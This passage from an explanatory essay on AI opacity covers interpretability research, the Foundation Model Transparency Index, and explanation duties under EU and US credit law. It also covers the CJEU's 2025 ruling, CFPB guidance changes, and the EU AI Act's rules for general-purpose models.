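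*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the work to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model that anyone can download. For some small models, then, a person with access to the parameters could say what many of them mean.

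Developers choose opacity in language models, but the alternative now available needs hundreds of times more compute and can do much less. By contrast, a court that uses COMPAS could replace it with three rules and lose almost no accuracy, according to Rudin's evidence.

### What companies could publish

Companies could fill other gaps with little effort, because they already have the information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Its first edition, in October 2023, gave ten companies an average of 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The editions did not all cover the same companies, which may account for some of the change. The technology is an unlikely explanation for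 the fall, because neural networks did not become harder to describe in 2025.

The 2025 index found that companies tend to publish their test results but say much less about their methods. They seldom make the results easy to reproduce, and they seldom report how much the test questions overlap with the training data. A developer can check for overlap by searching its own data, which outsiders usually cannot do. The researchers suspect that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

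Full disclosure would still leave the gap in the developers' own knowledge. Burrell separated secrecy from the mismatch with human reasoning, and a system can have either one without the other:

| | People can follow it | Nobody can fully follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | The three rules from CORELS | Pythia-70m |
| **Secret** | COMPAS, if Rudin is right | GPT-6 Astra |

If OpenAI published Astra's parameters, Astra would move up a row but stay in the same column.

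Secrecy can make the technical problem worse. Rudin points out that outsiders might easily work out a simple secret formula from its results, which gives a company a reason to make the formula complicated. Publishing a model's parameters lets more people study it. Because Meta had released Llama's parameters, Transluce could investigate why the model wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9.

### When a company says it cannot explain

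In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found, in a final ruling, that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information or given an adequate reason why it could not. The customer asked another court to enforce the ruling, and that court asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

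In 2018 Rudin complained that European law did not clearly require an explanation to be faithful to the model. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The words "actually applied" suggest that the law does require this faithfulness.

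Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* reports that the second Austrian court's expert wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula and the values it had assigned to the customer. But the CJEU decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description would be concise and intelligible enough, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. A company therefore cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a model's parameters.

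The judges suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The applicant who scored 450 under the simple credit formula, and needed 480, would have got the loan by missing no payments, using 40 per cent of the credit limit instead of 50, or earning 47,500 instead of 40,000. A lender with a neural network could produce a similar list by changing the inputs and running the network again, without understanding any of its weights. The ruling therefore probably does not outlaw opaque models, though their owners may struggle to describe the principles that the models actually apply. Rudin doubts that such lists are enough for important decisions, partly because the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

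Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must still show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

American lenders must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that they cannot just say an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

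One method the commentary accepts is to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Suppose those people average 120 points for income, −120 for credit use and −12 for missed payments under the simple formula. The refused applicant has 160, −150 and −60. The largest shortfall is 48 points for missed payments, followed by 30 for credit use, so the lender gives those two reasons.

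A neural network may not assign separate points to each factor. If it deducts 100 points only when someone has both missed a payment and used half of the credit limit, the lender has to decide how much of the deduction to attribute to each factor. The commentary does not prescribe a single method, so two lenders could give different reasons for the same decision.

In 2022 the CFPB acknowledged that the reasoning behind some models' outputs "may be unknown to the model's users, including the model's developers", as the law firm Orrick (2022) reported. The CFPB added that lenders could not lawfully use a model that left them unable to give the required reasons. Its *Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence.

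On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew this circular and a later one on the same duty, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Mondaq's *CFPB rescinds 67 guidance documents* reports that the bureau was withdrawing dozens of documents at once and said it would reissue guidance only if that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The bureau was applying this general policy and did not find that lenders may plead ignorance. The regulation itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the official commentary still included that duty in August 2026.

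A later change may help lenders with opaque models more. In April 2026 the CFPB removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its lending rules, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A criterion that looks neutral now breaks those rules only if the lender intends it as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race. The American hospital score disadvantaged Black patients although race was not an input, and a credit model could do the same. A lender that does not know its model contains such a stand-in can hardly have intended it, so ignorance might help the lender against a charge of discrimination, even though it does not excuse a failure to give reasons.

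The EU's AI Act also applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025 it has required providers of new models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, to document each model's training, testing and evaluation results. They must also give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must do further testing, including deliberate attacks on the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act does not require anyone to explain what each parameter does, which no provider could do.
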